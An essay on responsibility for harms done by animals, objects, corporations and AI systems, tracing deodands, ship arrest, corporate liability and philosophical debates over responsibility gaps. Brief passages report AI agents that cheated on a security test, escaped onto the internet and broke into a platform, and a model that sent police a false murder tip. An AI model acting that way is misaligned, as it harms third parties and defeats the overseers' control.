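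Some of the famous cases are also doubtful. Many writers have relied on a 1906 book by E. P. Evans, which describes monks near Paris burning a convicted pig in 1266. Colin Frank checked the French text for *The Pig That Was Not Convicted of Homicide* and found no trial in it. The pig burned in a "cour", which here probably means a courtyard rather than a law court, and the man in charge was the abbey's steward, whose job was mostly administrative. Frank's doubts do not extend to MacGregor's receipts, which are much firmer evidence.

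Church courts handled cases against insects and rodents, which were impractical to execute. *Vermin Trials* (Leeson, 2013) reports that French, Italian and Swiss communities sued these pests for destroying crops over a period of about 250 years. In 1519 a court at Glurns appointed a lawyer for some field mice so that they would "have nothing to complain of". In 1541 another court gave the locusts of Lombardy six days to leave or be cursed.

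Leeson, an economist, argues that the trials of pests protected the church's income. Farmers owed about a tenth of their crops and livestock in tithes and could cheat in many ways. The church threatened to punish cheating with the same curses it used on pests. Pests usually move on or die eventually, and when they did so after a verdict, the curse seemed to have worked. A short trial made a disappearance more impressive but also less likely. The theory explains why anyone would put beetles on trial, but Leeson infers the motive from the incentives and does not apply the theory to pigs.

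### The engine that killed a passenger

Under English law, from the Middle Ages until 1846, if a moving object or an animal caused someone's death, the Crown could claim it or its value as a deodand (from the Latin for "to be given to God"), regardless of the owner's conduct. The proceeds were meant for pious purposes, such as masses for the dead person's soul. Lord Campbell introduced the bill to abolish deodands. According to Hansard, he told the House of Lords in 1845 that he would lose his sword if someone took it without permission and killed a man with it.

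Coroners' juries applied the rule with some discretion. Butler (2020), in *Carts, Ships, and Trains*, describes a ten-year-old boy who had an epileptic seizure on a ship at Boston in Lincolnshire in 1386, fell onto some rocks and died. The jurors could have taken the ship, but they blamed the rocks and valued them at fourpence. A bishop's officials were less merciful in 1313, when they claimed £50 that a drowned servant had been carrying in the lining of his shirt, as though the coins had killed him. Both decisions were really about how much a living owner should lose.

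By the 19th century juries were using deodands to punish negligence. When a train ran into a landslip at Sonning in 1841 and killed several passengers, a jury put a deodand of £1,000 on the engine and carriages. Campbell complained that juries had turned the law upside down by sparing careful owners and penalising careless ones. Their reason was understandable, because a passenger who broke a leg through a railway's negligence could sue, but the family of a passenger who died could not. A deodand at least made the company pay, though the money went to the Crown or a local lord rather than to the family.

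Butler credits railway interests with much of the push to abolish deodands. But Campbell would not abolish them unless bereaved families gained the right to sue, because he wanted railway directors to remain careful. Hansard records his warning in April 1846 that railway companies would resist his proposals in the House of Commons, where one company alone could muster 80 votes. Parliament passed both bills that year. The law no longer treated the engine as the culprit, and bereaved families could sue the company for its negligence.

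### Suing the ship

Admiralty courts, which hear maritime cases, still allow claims against a ship. Holmes imagined a collision between two ships, the *Ticonderoga* and the *Melampus*, that was the fault of the *Ticonderoga*'s crew. The *Ticonderoga*'s owner had leased her to someone else, who chose the captain, so neither the owner nor the owner's employees were at fault. A court can nevertheless arrest the ship and sell her to pay for the damage. By contrast, if a stable hired out a horse and cart and the customer ran someone down, nobody would think of seizing the cart.

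John Marshall, the US chief justice, defended holding the ship itself answerable by saying that a vessel "acts and speaks by the master". Holmes believed that such judges partly meant this literally, and that the practice came from the same habit of mind as the deodand. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, offer a more practical explanation. The owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies, while the ship is in the harbour. An owner who wants the ship back has to come to court and deal with the claim. Holmes accepted that this had helped the practice survive, so the two explanations differ mainly on how it began.

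So the slave owner, the railway and the shipowner paid, whoever or whatever was nominally at fault. Killing the French pigs raised no money, but a public hanging may have helped a village to settle its feelings about a dead child. Neither purpose required an animal or an object to have any of the capacities that make a person responsible. According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), nothing in the formal concept of a legal person excludes animals. Lawyers usually deny animals legal agency because they cannot bear duties, deliberate or bring a claim. Companies are the hard case because they can arguably do all three.

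### How a company acts and knows

A company can act only through people, so courts need rules about whose acts and knowledge count as the company's. Some of these rules are simple. If the directors vote to buy a factory, the company has decided to buy it, and if an employee injures someone in the course of the job, the company is liable.

It is harder to decide when a company is guilty of a crime, and countries have chosen different rules. US federal courts can convict a company for a crime that almost any employee committed while doing their job, if the employee meant at least partly to benefit the company. English courts traditionally looked for an offender senior enough to be the company's "directing mind and will". In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords acquitted the supermarket chain of making a misleading price offer because the person who had failed to check the shelves was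 only a store manager. The English rule made large companies harder to convict than small ones, where the owner does nearly everything. In 2023 Parliament extended it to cover economic crimes by senior managers.

Knowledge can be scattered among a company's employees. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. The bank had to report such withdrawals and did not. The appeals court allowed the jury to add together what different employees knew. If one clerk knew about the withdrawals and another knew the reporting rule, the jury could treat the bank as knowing both, even if no single employee did.

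The US Supreme Court accepted corporate criminal liability in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). The railroad's managers had secretly refunded part of the published freight rate to sugar shippers. The Elkins Act of 1903 prohibited such rebates and attributed the acts of a railroad's employees to the railroad. A jury convicted the company and its assistant traffic manager. The company objected that the fine would punish its shareholders, who had not authorised a crime and had no chance to defend themselves.

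The court's reasoning was almost entirely practical. Companies already had to pay for their agents' civil wrongs, and criminal penalties went only a step further. The railroad had profited from the rebates. Corporations handled nearly all interstate commerce, and Congress could not stop the practice by punishing individual employees. The justices dismissed the idea that a company cannot commit a crime as an "old and exploded doctrine". They attributed the manager's intent to the railroad, without finding that it had a mind of its own. *Operational Agency* (2026), a law article about AI, accordingly treats corporate criminal liability as an extension of an employer's liability for its staff.

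That extension can backfire, because a company that is liable for every crime its monitoring uncovers has a reason not to monitor. *Operational Agency* cites the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen, who argues that liability should depend on how much a company invests in monitoring and policing itself.

### Can a group deserve blame?

The 1909 decision did not settle whether a company can be to blame or merely has to pay. In "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979), the philosopher Peter French argued that it can be to blame. A company has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisational chart and rules for recognising when a decision is the company's own. Suppose three executives vote to join a price-fixing cartel, one for a bribe and the others for their careers. If the votes follow the company's procedures and policies, they are also the company's decision to join. The company's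 reason may be higher profits, even though the executives had other reasons.

A critic can reply that this merely renames the executives' decision. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit used a puzzle about voting to try to show that it does more than that. In one of Pettit's examples, three people who own and work in a firm must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a device that prevents electric shocks. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the device works and they can afford the lost pay.

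| | Serious danger? | Device works? | Loss affordable? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Carla | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each person's are consistent. If the firm wants consistent views that it can explain to outsiders, it can't take a majority vote on everything. It could vote on the three reasons and accept whatever follows, but then it will buy a device that none of its members thinks it should buy. List and Pettit concluded that a group's judgements are not just a tally of its members' judgements on the same question. They held that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and assess the options, and controls which it chooses.

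Manuel Velasquez argued in 1983 that an act belongs to whoever forms the intention and moves their own body to carry it out. In a company, only human beings can do this, so he concluded that only the members can be blamed, and that punishing the company harms people who may have done nothing wrong.

List and Pettit replied by comparing a company to water boiling in a sealed flask. When the glass cracks, a particular molecule breaks it, but the boiling made it nearly certain that some molecule would. Likewise, an employee carries out the act, while the company's procedures ensure that someone will. Both the employee and the company can have control, so blaming the company does not excuse the employee. List and Pettit also worried about harm for which no individual is sufficiently to blame. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing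 193 people. An official inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the manslaughter case against the company collapsed because prosecutors could not prove the offence against anyone senior enough to represent it.

The reply deals fairly well with control, but the voting puzzle proves less than it seems to. A spreadsheet could produce the same surprising result from three sets of votes, and nobody would resent it. A company is a better candidate for blame because the people in it can understand a complaint, feel ashamed of what they did together and change the procedure. If so, the company may really be responsible, but through capacities that its members supply. That makes it a weak precedent for a machine, which has no members to supply them.

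Velasquez's point that punishing a company hurts its innocent members still holds. Shareholders lose money when a court fines their company, though ordinarily no more than they invested. Roman law gave masters much the same protection by limiting their liability for a slave's wrong to the loss of the slave. Employees who lose their jobs because of a fine have less reason than shareholders to accept this arrangement.

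### Pomeranians and wolves

In 2026 Harvard scholars Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain turned back to animals for a way to classify AI systems. They propose asking how dangerous a system is and how "domesticated" it is, meaning whether it has a responsible owner who can control it. Weinstock explained these questions in Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026).

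| | Accountable owner | No accountable owner |
|---|---|---|
| Less dangerous | Pomeranian: an airline's chatbot that offers a discount the airline does not want to honour | Fox: an agent that spreads false rumours about a programmer who rejected its code |
| More dangerous | Pit bull: a military AI system | Wolf: an agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

The scheme draws on medieval English law. According to Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, the English considered most dogs safe, regulated dangerous ones through their owners, tolerated foxes and set out to eliminate wolves. The history fits the scheme less well than this summary suggests. The Charter of the Forest (1217), which the group has been studying, is a precedent for managing risk but hardly one for compensating people who have been bitten. It regulated dogs largely to protect the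 king's deer, and owners in the royal forests had to have three claws cut from a dog's forefoot so that it could not chase game.

The second question also combines having an owner with being under control, though a machine can have one without the other. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI trying to cheat on a security test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Farrar presents this as one version of the wolf scenario. The agents had escaped control, but everyone knew whose they were, and OpenAI could pay for the damage.

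In 1676 an English judge said that someone who had kept a tame fox was not answerable for the damage it did after it escaped and grew wild. The Romans had taken a similar view of bears. Under Britain's Animals Act 1971, by contrast, the keeper of a dangerous species is liable without proof of fault, and remains its keeper after an escape until somebody else takes it on. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests similar rules for people who release AI agents, but concedes that a user may struggle to know that an agent is dangerous if it misbehaves only rarely and at random. Under such rules, many agents that appear to have no owner would turn out to be somebody's responsibility.

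Weinstock expects that some agents will be beyond even that rule. Agents may delegate to other agents through thousands of layers until nobody can connect the harm to a person, or keep running long after their owners have forgotten them. Leibo and colleagues suggest that courts could seize such an agent's funds, as they can seize a ship, though a victim would get nothing if the agent had no funds.

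It would be easier to stop agents from becoming untraceable. Weinstock suggests that a bank's website could turn away any agent without the equivalent of a dog collar identifying its owner, while a shop might let unidentified agents browse but not buy. The Philadelphia police could also have used such identification to find out whose agent had sent the false tip.

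## Does delegating a decision to a machine leave nobody responsible?

With a digital dog collar, the Philadelphia police could have learned whose agent had sent the tip, but not whether anyone at the company deserved blame for it. Some philosophers think that when a machine learns its own behaviour, often nobody deserves blame for the harm it causes. They say there is a responsibility gap when it seems that someone should be responsible for the harm but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. The idea dates from 2004, and philosophers have since challenged almost every step of the argument for it.

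### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias began *The responsibility gap* (2004) with how people divide responsibility for ordinary machines. An operating manual describes what a machine will do if the operator uses it properly, and so passes control from the manufacturer to her. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects that to happen.

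A manual can't specify how a machine will behave if the machine keeps learning after delivery. Matthias imagined a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but can't predict what the lift will do on a particular afternoon. The lift also has to try things that don't work to find out what does, so its errors are not simply defects.

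One can set out the argument in five premises:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they could control it and foresee what it would do.
2. The makers of a learning machine cannot control or foresee what it does once it has learned.
3. Its operators cannot either.
4. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
5. Somebody ought to be responsible for the harm.

It follows that nobody is responsible although somebody ought to be. Matthias saw only two options. We could stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close. He hardly argued for the fourth premise, because his subject was the human side. The fifth premise matters too, as another of his examples shows. A technician on Earth steers a Mars rover through a sandstorm, with a signal delay of 20 minutes, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is responsible,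 but society absorbs the cost, and few people would feel that somebody ought to be blamed.

One of Matthias's own cases suggests that he relied too heavily on foresight. A program looks for lung cancer in places that have no senior pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted more false alarms in return. When it tells a healthy woman that she has cancer, nobody foresaw that she would be misdiagnosed, but the designers knew that some patients would be. Matthias held that they were not responsible because they had done the best they could. That may well be right, but then they are cleared because they made a good choice rather than because they could not foresee the harm.

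Today's language models also differ from the lift because they do most of their learning before release, while the developer can still test them. They are still hard to predict because, as Matthias noted of neural networks in general, they store what they have learned in the strengths of their connections, and people have to infer it largely from behaviour. In an old-fashioned expert system, by contrast, an engineer can read and correct the rules. Developers can estimate a language model's failure rate by testing it, but they can't tell from this which particular failures will occur. The argument therefore depends on whether responsibility requires foreseeing particular failures or only their rate.

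### A weapon with its own reasons

Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about war. He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI recognizes that they want to surrender and kills them deliberately, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asked who should face trial when an AI does it.

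Sparrow considered the programmers first. They built the system to make its own choices, so blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. If they had warned the army that the system might attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk. The officer who sent the aircraft out could not control what it attacked, so it would be unfair to punish her for it. The machine did choose its target, but Sparrow thought nobody could meaningfully punish it, because it cannot suffer. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls this the classic statement of the argument.

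Sparrow defended the demand that somebody be responsible more fully than Matthias had. He held that a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it. In his view, an army that kills people without anyone being responsible treats them like vermin, and their families are entitled to know who decided to kill them and why. He therefore thought it would be wrong to use such weapons. He raised the same objection to anti-personnel mines, since nobody decides which people they kill.

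Sparrow accepted that some weapons people call autonomous, such as missiles that merely find their own way to a target, raise no new question of responsibility. His argument applies only to machines independent enough to relieve the officer of responsibility but not developed enough to bear any themselves. He thought even very advanced machines might meet both conditions. Yet he also wrote that autonomy and moral responsibility go hand in hand. On that view, a machine that was fully the author of its acts would be responsible for them.

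Sparrow's further claim, that nobody else can be responsible for what an agent does autonomously, is too strong even for human agents. A gangster who hires a killer is responsible for the murder, however freely the killer acts. A defender can reply that the gangster wanted the victim dead, whereas the officer did not want the prisoners killed. But a general who sends undisciplined troops into a town does not want a massacre either, and few people would excuse him for one just because the soldiers made their own decisions.

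### Unknown culprits and many hands

In a responsibility gap, nobody is responsible. This differs from a case in which somebody is responsible but nobody knows who. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge volume on AI edited by Nathalie Smuha, illustrates the second case with the example of stepping in chewing gum. Whoever dropped it is to blame but has long since left. Better records would solve that problem, but they wouldn't close a true gap, because even a complete record would show that nobody was to blame.

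A responsibility gap also differs from the problem of many hands, the political scientist Dennis Thompson's 1980 term for the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contributed to an outcome. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sailed with its bow doors open, the assistant boatswain who was meant to close them was asleep in his cabin. The officer who should have checked the doors did not make sure they were shut. The captain had no warning light on the bridge, and managers ashore had dismissed requests for one. According to the Cambridge chapter, several people were morally responsible for the disaster, and the difficulty is working out who was responsible for what, and to what extent.

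The philosopher Philip Pettit used the same ferry as an example of a gap. According to *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024), Pettit saw a deficit of responsibility because the individuals' faults did not seem to add up to enough for so many deaths. Da Silva defines a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that theories allow us to assign and the amount we strongly intuit is due. On this definition, a gap can remain even when several people are to blame, whereas on the Cambridge chapter's definition, one responsible person is enough to close it.

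The stricter definition is closer to what Matthias had in mind and is easier to apply. The looser one depends on a sense of how much blame a disaster calls for, which may be unreliable, since a fairly ordinary lapse can sink a ship. But the looser definition avoids an odd result. If an AI system ruined thousands of people and an investigation found one tester slightly careless, the stricter definition would imply that there was no responsibility gap.

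### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the argument runs several problems together. They distinguish four.

| Gap | What is missing | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody to blame for a wrong | Complex, unpredictable systems give everyone a good excuse | A crash involving an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
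| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to one another | Users do not understand the system they rely on | A doctor who cannot tell a patient why she made a diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain decisions to a public forum | Discretion moves from case workers to programmers and data analysts, often at private firms | Contractors who could not or would not explain errors in US welfare systems |
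| Active responsibility | People who recognise and fulfil a duty to prevent harm | Developers and users lack awareness, skill or motivation | A manager who sincerely believes that reducing a product's harms is not her job |

Matthias and Sparrow wrote mainly about culpability. The crash shows how everyone involved can have a good excuse. One company makes the car, another its digital systems and a third the software that learns, while the data come partly from other people's driving. Each company can truthfully say that its part alone did not produce the behaviour that caused the crash. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that large bureaucracies produced the same excuses before any machine could learn, so machine learning makes the problem worse but did not create it.

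Their moral accountability is close to Shoemaker's answerability, and their active responsibility is close to Hart's role responsibility. The doctor with the unexplained diagnosis may have done nothing wrong, but the manager is neglecting a duty, which normally gives people somebody to blame. Da Silva objects to using one name for all four gaps, since a remedy for one may not help with another. For instance, a law that makes officials explain an algorithm's decisions does not make anyone blameworthy for a harmful decision if nobody was at fault. Distinguishing the four gaps is still useful for testing replies to Matthias, because several of them address a different gap from the one he described.

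### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

According to the Cambridge chapter, a person can be responsible for harm without having control at the moment it happens. For example, a driver who knows she has epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She could not steer during the seizure, but she knew about the danger, was able to weigh it, and chose to drive. Philosophers call this tracing, because it follows responsibility back from the harm to an earlier act the person did control. The lawmakers Aristotle describes did the same when they punished drunken offenders. If tracing is sound, the first premise is false as it stands, because control over the earlier decision is enough for responsibility.

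The chapter applies this to a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and to someone riding in a self-driving car. They can't predict which civilian or cyclist the machine will hit, but they know, or should know, that it might hit one. An officer who arms a child is similarly responsible if the child shoots civilians, even though the officer can't control the child once the fighting starts.

Sparrow had used child soldiers to support the opposite conclusion. He thought that they make too many of their own decisions to be mere instruments of the officer, yet are too young to bear full responsibility, so nobody is fully responsible for the deaths they cause. The chapter's reading is more convincing, but responsibility is unusually easy to assign in this case, because giving a child a gun is already wrong and the deaths can be traced back to that fault. A hospital that carefully tests a diagnostic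 program, and finds that it misses fewer tumours than the doctors do, has committed no comparable fault by using it.

The same weakness appears if we suppose instead that the driver has had no seizures for ten years and her doctor has told her that it is safe to drive. Hardly anyone would then blame her for the cyclist's injury. Matthias had also anticipated part of the reply, accepting in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without a proper warning about their dangers. But he called this "a different point" from being responsible for what a lift did. It is a further question whether knowingly accepting a risk can be enough to make someone responsible, even without fault. The chapter concedes that there may be a gap when nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

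Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that Sparrow's officer has more control than Sparrow allowed, and that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also appeals to the military chain of command, which already spreads responsibility over people who did not fire the weapon. These replies deny the third premise, that operators lack control. A defender of the gap can answer that an officer can decide whether to launch a weapon without deciding whom it kills. Commanders of human troops don't always decide this either, but they can question their soldiers, discipline them and put the guilty on trial. How much of this an officer could do with a machine depends on the machine and the time available.

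Tracing and command therefore deal well with careless or reckless delegation, which probably accounts for a large share of real cases. In the Philadelphia case, the choices to examine are the wording of the instructions and the use of random pages on the live web. Tracing finds someone to blame if those choices were careless, but not if they were reasonable given what was known in July 2026.

### Harm without a culprit

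Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accepted in 2016 that some harms from autonomous weapons would have no culprit, but denied that this was new or wrong. A bridge may collapse even though its engineers took every reasonable precaution, and then nobody is to blame or should be. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explain, Simpson and Müller wanted society to reduce both the total risk from a technology and the risk to each person it affects. Engineers would have to keep failures as rare as is technically feasible. By treating a failure within the permitted level as an accident, Simpson and Müller in effect denied the fifth premise.

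Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this argument nearly assumes its own conclusion. Engineers know roughly what reasonable care means for a bridge, but lawyers still disagree about what it means for a system whose behaviour its makers can't fully predict. Until there is a standard, nobody can say whether a given failure happened despite reasonable care. This is a fair objection to relying on the scheme now, but it doesn't show that a standard is impossible.

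Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp offered a more general version of this argument in 2023. They argued that harm done by an autonomous machine leaves no responsibility gap, because either the harm is blameless and no blame is missing, or designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. They thought the real problem was what they called a control gap, which arises when a machine is riskier than is morally acceptable.

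A defender can reply that some machine harms do not look like accidents. Himmelreich's definition of a gap helps explain why. It requires that a very limited agent does something for which nobody is responsible, but for which a human who did the same thing would be. A landslide or a collapsing bridge is not an agent, but Sparrow's aircraft is, and it does something that would be murder if a pilot did it. A false statement to the police about a killing is also the sort of thing we would blame a person for.

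This reply is only as strong as its comparison between the machine and a person. If Sparrow's aircraft really held the prisoners' lives in contempt, their families would have something to resent, and calling the bombing an accident would leave out that contempt. If the tip to the police had no intention or attitude behind it, it was an accident, even though it looked like a lie. People may still look for someone to resent, but their resentment would not show that blame was deserved. The more a machine resembles an agent, the stronger the case for the fifth premise, and the harder it is to assume, as the fourth premise does, that the machine cannot be responsible.

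### Too many people to ask

Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no responsibility gap because responsibility includes more than blame. Even if nobody deserves blame, people may still be able to ask for reasons and get them. Da Silva replies that an explanation does not satisfy every demand. Someone who has lost a leg because of a faulty system may want compensation or an apology as well as an account of how the software worked.

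Maximilian Kiener claims in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that AI creates too much responsibility. He holds that a person must answer for a harm if she helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, whether or not she was at fault. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. It differs from strict liability in law because the person owes an answer, and she can still escape blame by showing that she took care.

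Kiener's main example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to call it bad luck and drive off. Kiener argues that the parents have a right to hear from him what happened and that he took proper care, even if they already know the facts. Drawing on the legal philosopher John Gardner, Kiener reasons that a duty we have failed to fulfil still requires the next best thing. For example, a father who could not take his children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise.

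Suppose that a self-driving car speeds up because it mistakes a short break in the fog for clear weather, and skids because its owner has fitted tyres that grip poorly. The engineer and the owner each contributed to the crash, and each had a duty to guard against crashes. Kiener holds that both must answer for the whole crash. He quotes Michael Zimmerman, who wrote that "responsibility is not to be cut up, like a pie". In reality, testers, interface designers, safety consultants and regulators would have to answer too. This creates a practical problem, because the victim cannot question everybody and picking out a few people would be arbitrary. Kiener suggests that someone in a suitable position could step forward and take responsibility, so that others could fairly hold them to it.

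Kiener thus rejects the first premise, at least if "responsible" means "answerable", since his condition does not require control or foresight. Shoemaker would disagree, because he thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the lorry driver's accident does not reflect his. One could also agree that driving off would be callous without accepting that the driver was responsible for the death. Perhaps the accident gives him a new duty to show concern, much stronger than the one bystanders have.

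Someone who believes there is a responsibility gap will say that Matthias and Sparrow were looking for somebody to blame, and that Kiener has not provided one. Kiener replies that they must then explain why we still need blame once everyone involved has given a proper answer. A more immediate weakness in his argument is the quality of those answers. "I did my best, but I failed" means a good deal coming from the lorry driver, but very little coming from the two-hundredth engineer on a project, who may never have heard of the crash. Kiener has shown that there will usually be people to ask, but not that together they can explain why the machine did what it did.

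### An impossibility theorem

Zimmerman's remark about the pie bears directly on the most ambitious recent defence of the gap. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to prove mathematically that responsibility cannot be fully assigned in some groups of people and AI agents. They give each member of the group a share of responsibility for an outcome, including the AI agents, and impose four conditions:

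- Only members who had a causal effect on the outcome can have a share.
- No member's share can exceed the probability with which that member could foresee the outcome.
- At least one member must have a share above some minimum.
- The shares must add up to 1.

The theorem concerns groups in which people and AI agents react to one another in a loop. A doctor might correct a diagnostic program, for example, whose next output affects what a second program recommends to the doctor. For each AI agent in such a loop, Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let *a* be the lowest result among these agents. They argue that for some outcomes of the loop nobody in it can foresee the result with a probability above 1 − *a*. If the smallest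 loop has *n* members, then

total responsibility ≤ *n* × (1 − *a*)

The shares must add up to 1, so the conditions conflict whenever *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. With the doctor and two programs, *n* is 3 and the limit is about 0.67. If *a* is 0.7, each of the three can have a share of at most 0.3. Their shares then add up to at most 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. More audits or oversight boards would not help unless they also made the agents less autonomous.

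The algebra is simple, so the result depends on the conditions, and the limit on foresight is the least plausible of them. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a sleeping stranger, who dies. He could foresee the death with a probability of one in six, so under this condition his share of responsibility can't exceed a sixth. Nobody else did anything, so the other five sixths are unassigned, even though the case involves no AI agent and no loop. Yet almost everyone would hold him fully responsible. Tibebu and Shemtaga maintain that groups without such loops can always meet all four conditions, but their proof assumes that the members' chances of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 1, and here they add up to only a sixth.

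Unpredictable acts probably do not make an outcome unpredictable, either. An agent with a low failure rate is still almost certain to fail at some point in a long run of tasks, even if nobody can say when. If an outcome is very likely whatever the agents do, it is easy to foresee, however independent they are.

The requirement that shares add up to 1 again assumes that responsibility is a fixed total to be divided. If the engineer and the owner must each answer for the whole crash, there is no such total. Courts often make each of several wrongdoers liable for the entire loss, although the victim can collect it only once. Tibebu and Shemtaga mention this rule in defence of their requirement, but it fits Kiener's view better. They also acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if responsibility can belong to the group as a whole.

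They tested the theorem on 3,000 artificial groups with random levels of autonomy. They acknowledge that this checks whether the formulas are consistent, not whether the model describes real systems. Their hospital example uses invented figures and comes out at 0.175, far below its limit of 0.67. The result is a useful warning about methods that divide blame into percentages according to how much each party could foresee, but it does not show that nobody is left responsible.

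### An older dispute

In *Responsibility gaps and technology*, Oimann and Tollon (2025) argue that the whole debate repeats an older one about how reactive attitudes such as resentment relate to responsibility. In their view, the question is whether people are responsible because it is appropriate to hold them responsible, or whether it is appropriate to hold them responsible because they already are. They conclude that the trouble comes from how we think about responsibility, not from advanced technology.

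The choice between these views affects what could close a responsibility gap. If our practices of holding people responsible come first, as some readers of Strawson believe, we could come to expect more of those who deploy machines and justifiably blame them when they fall short. If responsibility instead depends on prior facts about control and knowledge, new expectations cannot supply the missing control or knowledge, though they may create new duties that people could neglect. Technology matters on either view because it determines how often nobody has the control or the knowledge.

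Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, now considers the concept of a responsibility gap defective and wants to replace it with two narrower ones. An epistemic responsibility gap is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame. A control misalignment means that control over a machine is not distributed as it should be. Neither concept covers the case that interested Matthias, in which everyone knows all the facts and still nobody is to blame. But they describe the Philadelphia case rather well. The police could not tell who was behind the tip, which is an epistemic gap. For weeks nobody at Anthropic noticed what the model had sent, which is a control misalignment whether or not anybody deserves blame for it.

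## Can someone answer for a risk when nobody foresaw the harm?

Nobody at Anthropic is known to have foreseen that its model would send the police a false tip about a murder. But people there chose to run the model on random pages of the live web, and one can judge that choice without asking whether anyone foresaw the tip. Matthias thought a person could be blamed for an outcome only if they could foresee and control what the machine did. Blame for imposing a risk requires only that someone exposed other people to a danger they knew about, or should have known about, without a good enough reason.

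In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Zoë Porter (2021) imagines a care home with lifting robots that adapt to each resident. A resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a loud lawnmower is running outside, a combination nobody had foreseen, and the robot wrenches his shoulders and wrists. Porter traces responsibility back to the people who decided to delegate the lifting, namely the manager who deployed the robots and the people who designed and approved them for that job. In her view, they are to blame if they were negligent or if the purpose did not justify the risk. Even a careful engineer can therefore be to blame. If the home had bought the robots only to impress visitors, for example, careful testing would not make up for the injuries.

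### When may we put other people at risk?

Almost everything we do puts somebody else at risk. Driving through a town slightly raises the chance that a resident will die that day. If residents had an absolute right not to be exposed to risk, nobody could drive there. In a 2012 survey of the subject, Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff called this the problem of paralysis.

Allowing a risk whenever its expected benefits exceed its expected harms ignores who bears the harms and who gets the benefits. Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives the example of a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who will then have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. Or she can release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending in the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths and releasing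 the gas means 10, so under the rule she should send him in. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse to send him in because that would be unfair to him. Similarly, a polluting factory may make a country richer while the people next door bear the whole health risk and get little of the money.

Requiring everyone's consent would respect the people exposed to a risk, but any neighbour could then veto a factory, and any resident could veto traffic. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines a compromise in which a risk violates someone's rights only above a certain threshold. Robert Nozick had already raised an objection to this in 1974. People who believe in rights think that stealing even a penny violates them, so they have no obvious reason to disregard small probabilities. *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) tries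 to answer this by adding a second notion of risk, linked to what is normal, to the one based on probability. If a careful driver kills somebody, something out of the ordinary has probably happened, whereas a drunk driver's crash hardly needs a special explanation.

Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk and asks what can override it. Drivers endanger one another, and each gains from being allowed to drive, so they exchange equal risks. People can also exchange different risks. I may live near a factory that makes something you use, while you live near one that makes something I use. Hansson does not think mutual advantage is enough, because a class that did all of a society's dangerous work might still be slightly better off than with no society at all. He concludes that a person may be exposed to a risk only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her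 advantage.

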